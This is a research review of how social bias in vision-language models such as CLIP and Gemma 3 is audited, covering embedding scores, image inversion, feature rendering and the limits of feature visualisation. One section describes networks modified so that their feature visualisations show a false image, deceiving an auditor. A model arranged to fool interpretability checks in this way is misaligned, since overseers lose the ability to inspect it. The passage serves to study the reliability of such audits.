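Backgrounds are easier to control with generated pairs. An auditor generates two images with the same hospital corridor, uniform and pose, one showing a man and the other a woman, and compares the vision-language model's scores for "nurse". A difference in scores can be attributed to gender only if nothing else in the image changes. But the generator has also learned associations, and may make the woman younger, change her expression or soften the light. If it relies on a CLIP text encoder, as Stable Diffusion does,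 the test images may contain the same associations the auditor is trying to measure.

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, faced similar problems with generated pictures of objects. They inspected every picture by hand and discarded those that lacked the intended property. They also generated each object separately and combined the pictures with a program, so the generator couldn't make one object more prominent than the other. Pictures of pairs of people can be inspected in the same way, but it is much harder to paste a person into a scene without visible traces.

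### Correlating embedding scores with search results

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* directly tests whether the two kinds of score agree. It covers three models (a small CLIP, a larger CLIP and BLIP-2) and six groups (Asian, Black and White men and women). The faces come from the Chicago Face Database, which has 597 standardised portraits of people who stated their own race and gender. A neural network blended pairs of portraits within each group to produce 1,000 images for each.

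In one of the eight experiments, the study gives each image w of, for example, a Black woman an embedding score:

es(w, A, B) = [mean_{a ∈ A} cos(w, a) − mean_{b ∈ B} cos(w, b)] / SD_{x ∈ A ∪ B} cos(w, x)

A contains the 25 most pleasant words in a lexicon of about 20,000, and B contains the 25 most unpleasant, all in neutral sentences. This score describes a single image, unlike the effect size d. The model then retrieves the 500 sentences closest to the image, and the extrinsic score is their average pleasantness according to human ratings. Spearman's ρ compares how the two scores rank the 1,000 images. It is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

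The other experiments reverse the search, so that text retrieves images, or measure how often a group appears in the results instead of how pleasant the results are. Together they produce 114 correlations, with a mean of 0.83 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Of these, 42 are baselines, which test, for example, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 concern bias and average about 0.82. The lowest reported correlation is 0.51, for Asian men in BLIP-2, when phrases naming the group were used to retrieve photographs.

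These correlations are high, but the study's design makes some agreement almost inevitable. Zero-shot retrieval, which uses the model without further training, ranks items by cosine similarity, and the embedding score is calculated from the same similarities. The 50 words in A and B are also among the candidates that an image can retrieve. An image close to the pleasant words will tend to score high on both measures. The agreement need not be perfect, because the 500 nearest sentences could have little to do with those 50 words. The study shows that a short list of extreme words represents a model's wider ranking fairly well.

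The study addresses this objection by arguing that the relationship can't be trivial, since the correlations differ between groups. These differences rule out a mathematical identity, but they don't show that the embedding score predicts anything beyond the ranking. They may also have causes other than bias, such as how much the scores vary within a group.

The correlation in the example above compares images of Black women with one another, so it could be just as high if images of Black women and White women retrieved equally pleasant words on average. The evidence of a difference between groups comes from the average embedding scores, which after standardisation were −1.43 for Black women, 0.45 for White women and 1.21 for Asian women. The correlations also do not show that a model with a higher score gives more biased results than another model, because each one is computed within a single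 model. The study reports that larger models pass on more bias, but it bases this on only two versions of CLIP.

### When another model uses the embeddings

By contrast, *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, reports that bias scores for word embeddings do not correlate with bias in the applications that use them. The study tested word2vec and fastText embeddings in coreference systems, which work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in hate-speech detectors. A biased coreference system may fail when "she" is a farmer, and a biased detector may miss more abuse aimed at one group than at another.

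The researchers varied the embedding scores by making embeddings more or less biased. They either removed selected sentences from the training text or moved words in the finished embedding space. They then trained a new coreference system or hate-speech detector on each version and compared the change in the embedding score with the change in the system's errors. Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in all conditions. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For English hate-speech detection, the embedding score correlated positively with the share of abuse detected when the researchers had moved words, and negatively when they had edited the training text.

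Part of the disagreement may come from a mismatch between the embedding tests and the application tests. For example, there is little reason to expect a score for women and career words to predict how well a system detects abusive tweets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) used characteristic words from the application tests in the embedding tests as well. It found moderate to high correlations for some applications but little or none for others, so better-matched words help but don't fully resolve the disagreement.

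The extra training probably matters more than the change from words to pictures. A coreference system learns from its own examples which parts of an embedding to use, so it can ignore a gender difference or learn a new one. Zero-shot retrieval has no such step. The 2023 work by Cabello and colleagues cited in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* supports this explanation, since it found no consistent correlation in vision-language models after fine-tuning.

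Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether changing an embedding's bias changes an application's errors, which a developer trying to remove bias needs to know, while the retrieval study tested whether two scores rank the same images similarly. An embedding score is therefore most informative about a search engine that ranks directly by cosine similarity, and much less informative about a system like Pinterest's, where the embeddings feed dozens of other models.

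### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

A strong association doesn't always produce the expected answer, even when a model compares embeddings directly. CLIP links "lemon" with "yellow", but it tends to call a lemon purple when an eggplant is beside it. Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias and suggest that CLIP treats a picture as a "bag of concepts", without recording which colour belongs to which object.

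A toy calculation shows how the association itself can cause the error. Suppose that "lemon", "yellow", "eggplant" and "purple" are vectors of length 1, and that CLIP represents a picture or a phrase by adding up the concepts in it. Let r be the cosine similarity between each object and its usual colour, and let all other pairs be at right angles. For the picture with both objects,

cos(picture, "yellow lemon") = √(1/2) ≈ 0.71

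cos(picture, "purple lemon") = √((1 + r)/2)

If r is 0.5, "purple lemon" gets the higher score, 0.87. "Yellow" adds little to "lemon" because their vectors overlap, whereas "purple" also matches the eggplant. If r is 0, the phrases score the same, which fits the finding that CLIP chose roughly at random when the fruit had unnatural colours. The calculation also implies that stronger associations cause more errors. Yamada and colleagues found this pattern, with some noise, when they replaced colours with related words whose associations varied in strength.

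The error also occurs outside staged pictures of fruit. Yamada and colleagues inspected 100 of CLIP's mistakes on colour questions from a standard question-answering test and attributed about half to the same bias. In one picture, CLIP called a banana black because the scene included black-and-white portraits.

To compare models, they define a score

CAB = (a* − a + 1) / 2

where a is the share of answers with the right colour and a* the share with the other object's colour. A model that is always right scores 0, and one that always names the other object's colour scores 1. CLIP's a* was about 80% in one of their analyses and 93.2% in the comparison below.

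| Model and method | Right colour | Other object's colour | CAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, comparing embeddings | 1.1% | 93.2% | 0.961 |
| BLIP-2, comparing embeddings | 13.8% | 84.0% | 0.851 |
| BLIP-2, processing image and text together | 33.0% | 62.7% | 0.648 |
| BLIP-2, generating a caption | 35.9% | 55.8% | 0.599 |
| OFA, generating text | 85.5% | 7.8% | 0.111 |

BLIP-2 can answer in several ways, and its score changes considerably depending on which is used. An embedding test on BLIP-2 would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when it writes captions. OFA, which was trained only to predict sequences and not to match images with captions as CLIP was, had little of the bias.

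Fathi and colleagues extended the comparison in July 2026 to diffusion classifiers, which use an image generator to label pictures. The classifier adds noise to a picture and uses the generator to predict that noise under each candidate prompt, such as "a yellow lemon and another object" or "a purple lemon and another object". It then chooses the prompt with the smallest prediction error. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder, so differences in text encoding can't explain the results.

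With natural colours, OpenCLIP named the right colour in 11.2% of two-object pictures and the other object's colour in 86.7%, for a CAB of 0.88. The diffusion classifier's figures were 21.2% and 64.0%, for a CAB of 0.71. With unnatural colours, the two models' CABs were almost the same, at 0.37 and 0.36. The natural pictures were photographs and the unnatural ones came from DALL-E 3, so the image source changed along with the colours. But Yamada and colleagues saw a similar change in CLIP when they recoloured the original photographs, so the image generator is unlikely to explain the difference.

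The diffusion classifier also had the lower CAB for parts, materials, shapes, sizes and temperatures. Fathi and colleagues say that it was also more accurate on two-object pictures in every category, but their own results for materials contradict this. It was right 7.9% of the time, compared with 25.9% for OpenCLIP. The diffusion classifier named the other object's material in only 15.6% of cases, so most of its answers fitted neither object. CAB compares only correct answers with answers that fit the other object, so a model whose answers usually fit neither can score close to 0.5. The diffusion classifier's CAB also varied with wording, from 0.61 to 0.82 across 12 versions of the colour prompt. That range is wider than the gap between the two models.

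Diffusion classifiers were more vulnerable than OpenCLIP to other confounds. When Fathi and colleagues changed the background texture, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 72.4% for the diffusion classifier and from 97.5% to 90.1% for OpenCLIP. When the largest object favoured the wrong caption, the diffusion classifier was right 58.5% of the time and OpenCLIP 76.8%. The diffusion classifier adds up its errors over the whole picture, so large areas count for more, whether or not the prompt mentions them. An auditor using one to compare male and female nurses would have to match the backgrounds and figure sizes even more carefully than with CLIP.

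## How are images generated from a model's internal representations?

An embedding association test covers only the concepts on its lists, so it can't reveal a link between "nurse" and "hospital corridor" unless someone thought to compare them. Generating an image from the model's representation of "nurse" avoids this limit, because the image may contain a corridor or a woman that nobody asked about. An auditor can adjust an image's pixels until its CLIP embedding matches that of a prompt, or until its activations in one layer of a chat model match the prompt's. The auditor can also change a single feature of a CLIP embedding and pass the result to a separately trained image generator.

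### Inverting CLIP

CLIP has no component that produces images. But for any image and any text, a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower their cosine similarity. Making many such changes in a row is image synthesis by optimisation, and when the target is a CLIP embedding, researchers call it CLIP inversion. In early work on the method, Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, started from random noise x and maximised

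cos(V(A(x)), T(p)) − α TV(x) − β ‖x‖₁

Here V is CLIP's image encoder, T is its text encoder, p is the prompt, and A is a random alteration of the image. The two penalties have weights α and β.

The cosine term pulls the image towards the prompt, but on its own it tends to produce something that looks like static and still scores as an almost perfect match for the text. The alterations make this harder because a lemon still looks like a lemon after them, while a pixel pattern that exploits a quirk of the encoder often stops working. At each step, the program tilts the image by up to 30 degrees, shifts it, rescales it and changes its colours, and half the time it also adds noise. Total variation (TV) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it discourages speckle. The L1 penalty adds up the absolute pixel values, which discourages extreme ones. The image starts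 at 64 × 64 pixels, grows to 128 × 128 after 900 steps and to 224 × 224 after 1,800, and the program stops after 3,400.

The resulting images are often recognisable, even for odd combinations such as a panda mixing chemicals. They are less reliable at showing who does what. Kazemi and colleagues got a big kitten chasing a small dog from the prompt "A big dog chasing a small kitten". They connect this to Yamada and colleagues' finding that CLIP treats a prompt as a bag of concepts. So an inverted image of a doctor with a nurse would be poor evidence of which one CLIP associates with women.

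### Gender in inverted images

To measure gender associations, Kazemi and colleagues wrote ten prompts that didn't mention gender and generated 100 images for each, starting from different noise each time. A second, smaller CLIP model then labelled each image "man" or "woman". It labelled 98 of the 100 images "man" for "A successful student in university", and 97 to 99 for each of the firefighter, construction worker and mechanic prompts. It labelled all 100 images "woman" for each of three prompts: a nurse in a paediatric ward, a kindergarten teacher and a midwife.

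The same prompts with a gender added served as controls. With "female" in the prompt, the second model labelled every image "woman". With "male", it labelled 98 to 100 of the 100 images for each prompt "man", including all 100 of a male nurse, so it wasn't simply labelling anyone in a hospital ward "woman". The controls don't test ambiguous faces, for which the uniform might still determine the label.

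The result for the student is harder to interpret than the one for the nurse. The other neutral prompts about status described a criminal, a person with a low-paying job and a person with a high-paying job, and each produced men in 96 or 97 images. So "successful" or "university" probably doesn't explain the 98%. CLIP may associate any person of unstated gender with men, at least in this kind of prompt. Inverting "a person" with no further description would have helped separate the two explanations, but it wasn't among the ten prompts.

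The percentages also don't measure the strength of an association. Optimisation looks for the highest score it can reach; it doesn't sample images in proportion to how plausible they are. Suppose a picture of a female nurse has a cosine similarity with the prompt only 0.01 higher than an otherwise identical picture of a male nurse. If the program can reach both, nearly every run may still end with a woman. A result of 100 out of 100 is good evidence of the direction of a difference, but the difference could be small.

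### Sexual content and the training data

Some inverted images contained nudity even though the prompts did not mention it. Kazemi and colleagues counted these images with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, an automatic filter for sexual images. They used nine celebrities' names as prompts, generated 100 images per name, and repeated the experiment on three CLIP models with the same architecture but different training data.

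| Training data | All 900 images | Women's names (500 images) | Men's names (400 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original data | 43% flagged | 66% | 14% |
| LAION-400M | 25% flagged | 37% | 11% |
| LAION-2B | 14% flagged | 17% | 11% |

The difference between women and men is large for the first two models and much smaller for the third. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the variation to how carefully people curated each dataset. OpenAI's data and LAION-400M each contain about 400 million image–text pairs, so size alone can't explain why the models trained on them differ. But there is only one model per dataset, so some of the variation could come from differences in training.

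The filter also flagged images for harmless prompts such as "A beautiful landscape", in three separate attempts. Kazemi and colleagues searched a list of 11,913 words for those closest to the prompt's text embedding and found "scenic", "mountains" and similar words, none of them sexual. But when they searched for the words closest to the embedding of the generated image, several obscene words appeared. Comparing only the prompt with the word list would have missed this content. A search ranks existing photographs, whereas the optimisation created this image, so the result doesn't show that CLIP would return such images in a search for landscapes. Kazemi and colleagues also warn that what they found may not appear when people use CLIP in other ways.

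### Building an image from several resolutions

Inversion is ambiguous because many images share nearly the same embedding. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 150,528 colour values, which a common version of CLIP reduces to 512 numbers. Plain pixel optimisation usually finds an image that looks like noise to people, even though natural-looking images also match the embedding.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, make natural-looking results more likely by building the image as a sum of layers, from a single pixel stretched over the whole picture up to a full 224 × 224 grid, and optimising all the layers at once. Broad shapes and colours can then form in the coarse layers rather than entirely in the fine ones. When they optimised pixels directly, they got noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts and noise and using several CLIP models together gave some structure, and the full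 method gave coherent pictures.

CLIP also responds to text within images, so an image can match the prompt "volcano" by containing the word. Fort and Whitaker counter this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the target, which pushes the image away from anything that looks like text. They also report that some CLIP models made particularly bad generators for no obvious reason. An auditor who compares models by the images they generate could easily mistake a poor generator for a model with weak associations.

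More recent methods use real photographs to produce more natural images. *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D’Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pixel grid with a small neural network that computes a colour for each position, and adjusts that network. It also rotates the text embedding towards image embeddings, because CLIP places texts and images in slightly different regions and matching them directly can cause artefacts.

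D'Orazio and colleagues tested several methods on captions from MS-COCO. The usual measure of realism is FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, for which lower is better. Their own method scored 72.5, compared with 140.1 for Kazemi and colleagues' 2024 method and 121.6 for the best version of Fort and Whitaker's. But images from the Kazemi method had by far the highest similarity to their captions according to CLIP, 61.4 against 38.6 for D'Orazio's, so an image evidently doesn't have to be realistic to match its prompt very closely by this measure.

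The new method's images are more realistic, but they are weaker evidence of what CLIP associates with a prompt. The method starts from a blurred LAION photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, and during optimisation it keeps the image close to the embeddings of similar photographs. If the photograph it retrieves for "nurse" shows a woman, the optimisation starts from a woman, and CLIP may not be the source of the association. The 2024 method avoids this problem by starting from noise, though its images are less realistic.

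### Images from the layers of a chat model

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) applied image synthesis to the layers of the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a chat model. They chose a word, such as "Jupiter", and a layer, then generated an image to make its representation in that layer point in the same direction as the word's.

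To represent a word, Wybitul and colleagues send it to the model as a user message and average the activations at the word's tokens in the chosen layer. They then subtract the average activation of 100 other words, ranging from "gondola" to "knowledge", and call the result a concept vector. This centring matters because the activations of all words share a large common component. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although the parts that distinguish them point in opposite directions. Subtracting the common component (10, 0) changes the cosine similarity to −1.

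The image gives one activation per patch, and the method has to reduce these to a single vector as well. It first subtracts the average patch activation of a plain grey image. It then takes a weighted average of the patches with weights

α_i = softmax_τ(s_i + log g_i)

where s_i is the cosine similarity between patch i and the concept vector, and g_i is a bell-shaped function that is highest at the centre of the image. The softmax turns these values into positive weights that add up to one. Patches that already resemble the concept count for more, as do those near the middle, which encourages a single central object. The bell curve widens during the optimisation, so the object can spread outwards.

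The temperature τ sets how selective the average is. If two patches are equally far from the centre and one has a cosine 0.01 higher, that patch gets about seven times the weight of the other when τ is 0.005, but only 2% more when τ is 0.5. Wybitul and colleagues used 0.005 for layers 1, 5 and 30, and 0.5 for layers 10 to 25.

The image itself follows Fort and Whitaker's method, at 448 × 448 pixels:

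image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r upscale(P_r))

P_r is a square grid of adjustable colours with r pixels on each side. There are 23 such grids, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448, and the program enlarges them to full size and adds them up. The tanh function keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. The optimisation starts with all the grids at zero, which makes the image plain grey. It runs for 600 steps, and at each step the program shifts the image by up to 56 pixels and adds noise before passing it to Gemma.

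An optimised image always matches its target to some degree, so Wybitul and colleagues needed another way to tell whether it showed the concept. They asked GPT-5, which had no part in the optimisation, to say in one word what was in the image. An easier version of the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" They collected ten answers per image and question, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer named the concept.

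### Results for Gemma 3

The study covered 105 concepts and seven of Gemma's 34 layers. The table gives approximate recognition rates for layers 1, 5 and 10, where the method worked best.

| Concepts | Category named in the question | Category not named |
|---|---|---|
| Seasons | 50–75% | Almost none |
| Animals | 40% to just over 50% | 45% in layers 1 and 5 |
| Activities | 40–50% | 15% in layer 1, 30% in layer 10 |
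| Emotions | 30–60% | Almost none |
| Objects | 25% | 25% in layers 1 and 5, 40% in layer 10 |
| Cities | 25% | 15% in layers 5 and 10 |
| Celebrations, sports, school subjects, sensory words | 25% | Almost none |
| Famous people, nationalities, chatbot tasks such as translating | Near zero | Near zero |

Earlier studies found that text and images correspond only in a model's middle and late layers. Wybitul and colleagues point out that one of the methods behind that conclusion, LogitLens, reads activations with the components that produce the model's final output, which favours late layers. Their result for animals is good evidence of correspondence in earlier layers, since GPT-5 could have given any answer and still named the right animal nearly half the time. The rate for seasons is less impressive than it looks, because there are only four possible answers and guessing would be right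 about 25% of the time.

The categories also contain few concepts (ten animals and five cities, for example), so the rates are rough. Objects in layer 10 did better when the question gave no category, although that version should be harder.

The near-zero rates for famous people and nationalities matter most for audits of social bias. An auditor who wants to see how Gemma represents "French" or "Egyptian" gets no usable images. Gemma may still have visual associations with nationality, because an image can also fail when the optimisation fails, and Wybitul and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds. Kazemi and colleagues had earlier obtained recognisable images of celebrities by inverting CLIP. Wybitul and colleagues didn't test occupations, so their study has no counterpart to the CLIP results for nurses.

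In layers 15 and 20, recognition fell sharply in almost every category that had worked earlier. In layers 25 and 30, it partly recovered for animals, celebrations and cities, to about 15–25% with the category named, while most other categories stayed at zero. Layers 10 and 15 used the same optimisation settings, so a change of settings can't explain the drop between them. The drop also remained when a simple average of patches replaced the weighted one.

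A test with real photographs suggests a cause. Wybitul and colleagues compared the concept vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. In the early and late layers, each word was closer to its own fruit than to the other one. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to the noise than to any of the photographs, so maximising similarity in those layers does not favour images of fruit. When the researchers used only the best-matching patch of each photograph instead of the average, the correct fruit still ranked first in those layers, though narrowly. The information seems to be present in individual patches but lost when the method combines them.

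The collapse may also be specific to Gemma. InternVL3, an eight-billion-parameter chat model, produced recognisable images from its middle layers too, and its similarities separated apples from oranges at every layer. But Wybitul and colleagues used that model to generate images of only the animals. If an image from layer 15 of Gemma shows no trace of an association, the same method might well find one in another model.

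Many of the images spelled out the concept instead of depicting it, even at layer 1. The researchers didn't count these, but they note that successful images of cities and objects often contained text. An audit of visual associations needs to show which visual features Gemma associates with Paris or a kettle, but these images show only that it connects the written word in a picture with the same word in a prompt. Many other images were recognisable to GPT-5 but not easily to people.

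### Rendering one feature with a trained decoder

An auditor can use a network trained to turn embeddings into images instead of searching for pixels. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) introduced such a system, called unCLIP. Its decoder is a diffusion model trained on images paired with their CLIP embeddings. Given only an embedding, the decoder generates a new image that fits it, and a different random start gives a different image.

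Ramesh and colleagues used these variations to examine what CLIP's embeddings contain. An embedding probably includes the features that stay the same across its variations and omits those that change. One example used a photograph of an apple with a paper label reading "iPod". When comparing the photograph with captions, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98%, but the decoder, given the same embedding, generated apples and never an iPod. Comparing an embedding with captions can therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from rendering it as an image.

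An auditor can isolate a single concept to render by using a sparse autoencoder, because some of its features correspond to things like lakes or bread. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) set one of 65,536 features to a high value, 50, and all the others to zero. The autoencoder converts these values into a vector in CLIP's format, and unCLIP generates an image from it. In another version, the other features keep the values they have for a blank white image. An auditor could raise a "lake" feature in this way and count how often ducks appear in the images.

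Most features are not well suited to this method. Kulkarni and colleagues scored each feature on how well it matched a concept people can name and on how closely its rendered image resembled the 16 photographs that activated it most. Only 11.88% of features were above average on both scores. Another 14.53% had a clear meaning but rendered poorly, and 42.76% rendered well but had no clear meaning. Because the cut-offs are averages, these shares compare the features with one another and don't show how many would pass a fixed standard. Some renderings were partly or completely noise.

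Whether a feature renders well also depends on the system used. With an improved version of the autoencoder, Kulkarni and colleagues compared 1,329 concepts that they could steer both in unCLIP and in LLaVA, a chat model that answers in text. The correlation between the two sets of steering scores was only 0.06. The systems use different CLIP models and different layers, which may partly explain the low correlation. Still, a feature that produces no visible concept in unCLIP might work well in another system.

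### What the decoder adds

A decoder has to draw a complete picture even when the embedding leaves out some details. Suppose an embedding represents a nurse in a corridor but contains no information about gender. If 90% of the nurses in the decoder's training images are women, a decoder that has learned those proportions will draw a woman about nine times out of ten. An auditor who looks only at the pictures would wrongly attribute this association to CLIP. Drawing many variations, as Ramesh and colleagues did, wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a detail that appears in 90% of them looks much like one the embedding specifies.

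Research on reconstructing what people see from their brain activity has run into the same difficulty. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found that diffusion models could not faithfully recover images even from the images' true features. The pictures looked convincing and had roughly the right meaning, but the details came from the generator. According to a later review, *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), optimising an image to match the true features does recover the original. This favours the slower pixel-based methods when the auditor cares about details.

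How much a decoder contributes to gender associations is less clear. *LightFair* (2025) studied Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP's text encoder. For six occupations, it measured how far the text embedding of a gender-neutral prompt leaned towards male or female, and how far the generated images did. The text embeddings already leaned towards one gender, and the images leaned further, which *LightFair* interprets as amplification by the image-generating network. However, text and image embeddings may spread out differently, so the larger lean in the images isn't conclusive by itself. *LightFair* also reports that the network shows little bias when the prompt states a gender, as one would expect if the network mainly fills in what the embedding leaves open.

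*FAIRT2V* (2026), a study of video generators, attributes most of the gender bias in generated videos to the text encoder. Across 16 occupations with 100 videos each, the share of men and women closely followed the gender lean of the CLIP text embeddings. The videos would still follow the embeddings if the decoder amplified every slight lean into a strong one, because the occupations would keep their order. In that case, a generated image would be better evidence of the direction of CLIP's association than of its size.

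One partial remedy is to check each generated image against the embedding it is supposed to show. The decoder in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) steers the diffusion process towards that embedding and keeps the image whose CLIP features come closest to it. This rules out added details that noticeably change the embedding, but not those that barely affect it. For example, if the embedding has no information about gender, images of a male and a female nurse will match it equally well.

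A model can also describe a feature in words, without an image decoder. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a chat model a blank white picture, added one feature to the activations of its vision encoder, and asked the model what it saw. They compared this with the usual approach, in which a model looks at the photographs that activate a feature most and describes what they have in common. That approach can confuse a feature with its usual surroundings. For example, steering described one feature as dense, intertwining branches with berries, but the description based on photographs was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", which included a bird that was in the photographs but not part of the feature.

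To test the descriptions, Ferrando and colleagues generated new pictures from them and checked whether the feature responded. In Gemma 3, the feature responded more strongly to the generated picture than to a random photograph 67.5% of the time when the description came from steering, and up to 79.1% when it came from the photographs that most activated the feature. Combining both sources raised this to 83.8%. Random vectors of the same length did substantially worse than real features, so the descriptions depend on the feature. The descriptions also improved when a larger language model wrote them, so a vague description may be due to the language model that wrote it.

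Adding the same vector at every position in an image is a crude way to insert a concept. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Concepts Are Distributions*, found that a single direction can suppress an object in a chat model's visual tokens but doesn't reliably introduce an absent one. Real objects vary from patch to patch, and a repeated vector leaves out that variation. With CLIP as the vision encoder, storing four directions of variation along with the average was enough to insert objects. If steering with a "lemon" feature produces no lemon, the feature could still represent lemons, and the missing variation may explain the failure.

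## How far can images generated from internal representations be trusted?

CLIP inversion is a variant of an older technique, feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until it activates one unit of a network (a single neuron or channel) as strongly as possible. In the last layer of an image classifier, each unit stands for one class, such as "feather". Much of the evidence on the reliability of optimised images comes from these classifiers. This evidence only partly applies to association audits, because CLIP inversion maximises an image's similarity to a prompt, not the activation of a unit.

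### Networks built to show the wrong picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, modified a standard classifier, Inception-V1, to include a unit that responds to photographs of feathers but produces a picture of a donut when visualised. Optimisation starts with noise and ends with an image that looks little like a photograph, so a small detector network can distinguish the images being optimised from photographs at every step. Their detector correctly classified 99.49% of held-out test images.

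Let E be the detector's output, 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. Let F and D be the activations of the original feather and donut units, and k a very large number. The new unit computes

A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. For a photograph, the second term vanishes and A equals F. For a synthetic image, the first term vanishes and A equals D, so a program that tries to raise A draws a donut. Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit and shuffled all the visualisations. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a stored picture in place of the donut unit, the visualisation showed the Mona Lisa.

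Another version needs no detector. It relies on the fact that optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers gave a second network, ResNet-50, extra filters that stay at zero when activations are within the range that photographs reach. The optimised images for all 512 units in one layer then looked nearly the same, and the network's accuracy did not change.

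An inspector could find these extra parts by examining the architecture. But in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) falsified the visualisation of a CLIP feature without changing the model's architecture. The photographs that activated the feature most still showed what it detected.

All of this requires a developer who wants to deceive the auditor, which Geirhos and colleagues think is rarely plausible. They built the circuits mainly to prove that a network's behaviour on optimised images can be independent of its behaviour on photographs.

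### Comparing synthetic images with photographs, layer by layer

To find out whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues tested an unmodified Inception-V1. If a synthetic airplane explains how the network recognises airplanes, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of airplanes do. For each layer, they computed rank correlations between the activations of pairs of images and combined the averages into a score:

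(r_synthetic − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

r_same is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, r_different between photographs of different classes, and r_synthetic between a photograph and a synthetic image of its class. Suppose these are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32. The score is then (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1, so a synthetic airplane resembles real airplanes hardly more than a photograph of a cat does.

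Over ten randomly chosen classes, the score stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Photographs from a dataset with none of the network's training classes were also unusual inputs, but they resembled others of their own class much more than the synthetic images did, except in the last few layers. This suggests that being unusual inputs does not by itself explain the synthetic images' low scores.

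Geirhos and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Photographs of airplanes also share skies and runways, so a synthetic image that leaves these out will score lower on similarity to the photographs even if it represents the airplane accurately. However, scores are also low in layers that respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of an airplane ought to match.

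Even a picture with a high score can include objects that don't affect the model's response. In an example from the same paper, all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score high, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. The same could happen with a duck on a lake, so a convincing picture of two linked concepts doesn't reveal which of them the model responds to.

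### What the highest-scoring image can explain

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what any method of this kind can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function f that turns an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. The theorems concern how well anyone could predict f(x) for another image x from this information.

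Guessing halfway between f_max and f_min is never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. No prediction rule can guarantee a smaller error, according to the main theorem. For every rule and every function f, there is another function with the same visualisation for which the rule's largest error is at least that big. This holds even if the user knows that f is a neural network trained in the usual way, is piecewise linear, or never decreases as pixel values rise. The user also can't reliably tell whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, according to a second theorem. Among the function families in the paper, full guarantees exist only for constant functions and for straight lines in a single variable.

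An example adapted from one of the proofs needs only two pixels, x₁ and x₂:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂

g(x) = 0.9 + 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when only the first pixel is lit and their minimum of 0 when only the second is lit, so their visualisations are identical. But when both pixels are lit, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

In an association audit, f(x) would be the similarity between an image x and the text "a nurse". Even if the highest-scoring image shows a woman, a photograph of a male nurse could score almost as high or much lower. To find out which, an auditor has to score photographs of both male and female nurses.

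The theorems describe the worst case across every possible combination of pixel values. Nearly all of these combinations look like static, so a rule could fail by this standard and still work well on photographs. Geirhos and colleagues reply that very simple functions are counterexamples, but they do not establish how often training produces such functions. The argument also applies to visualisations made up of the photographs that activate a unit most, so it gives no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images.

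### Do the images help people predict a network's behaviour?

In experiments, photographs helped people predict what activates part of a vision model better than synthetic images did. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed participants images that activate part of Inception-V1 strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images as examples and 92% with photographs. Photographs also made their correct answers almost four seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the figures were 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With only one example image, they were about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than lay people.

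Photographs may have had an advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want explanations of how networks handle natural images. An auditor trying to find out how CLIP will rank a photo library wants the same kind of explanation.

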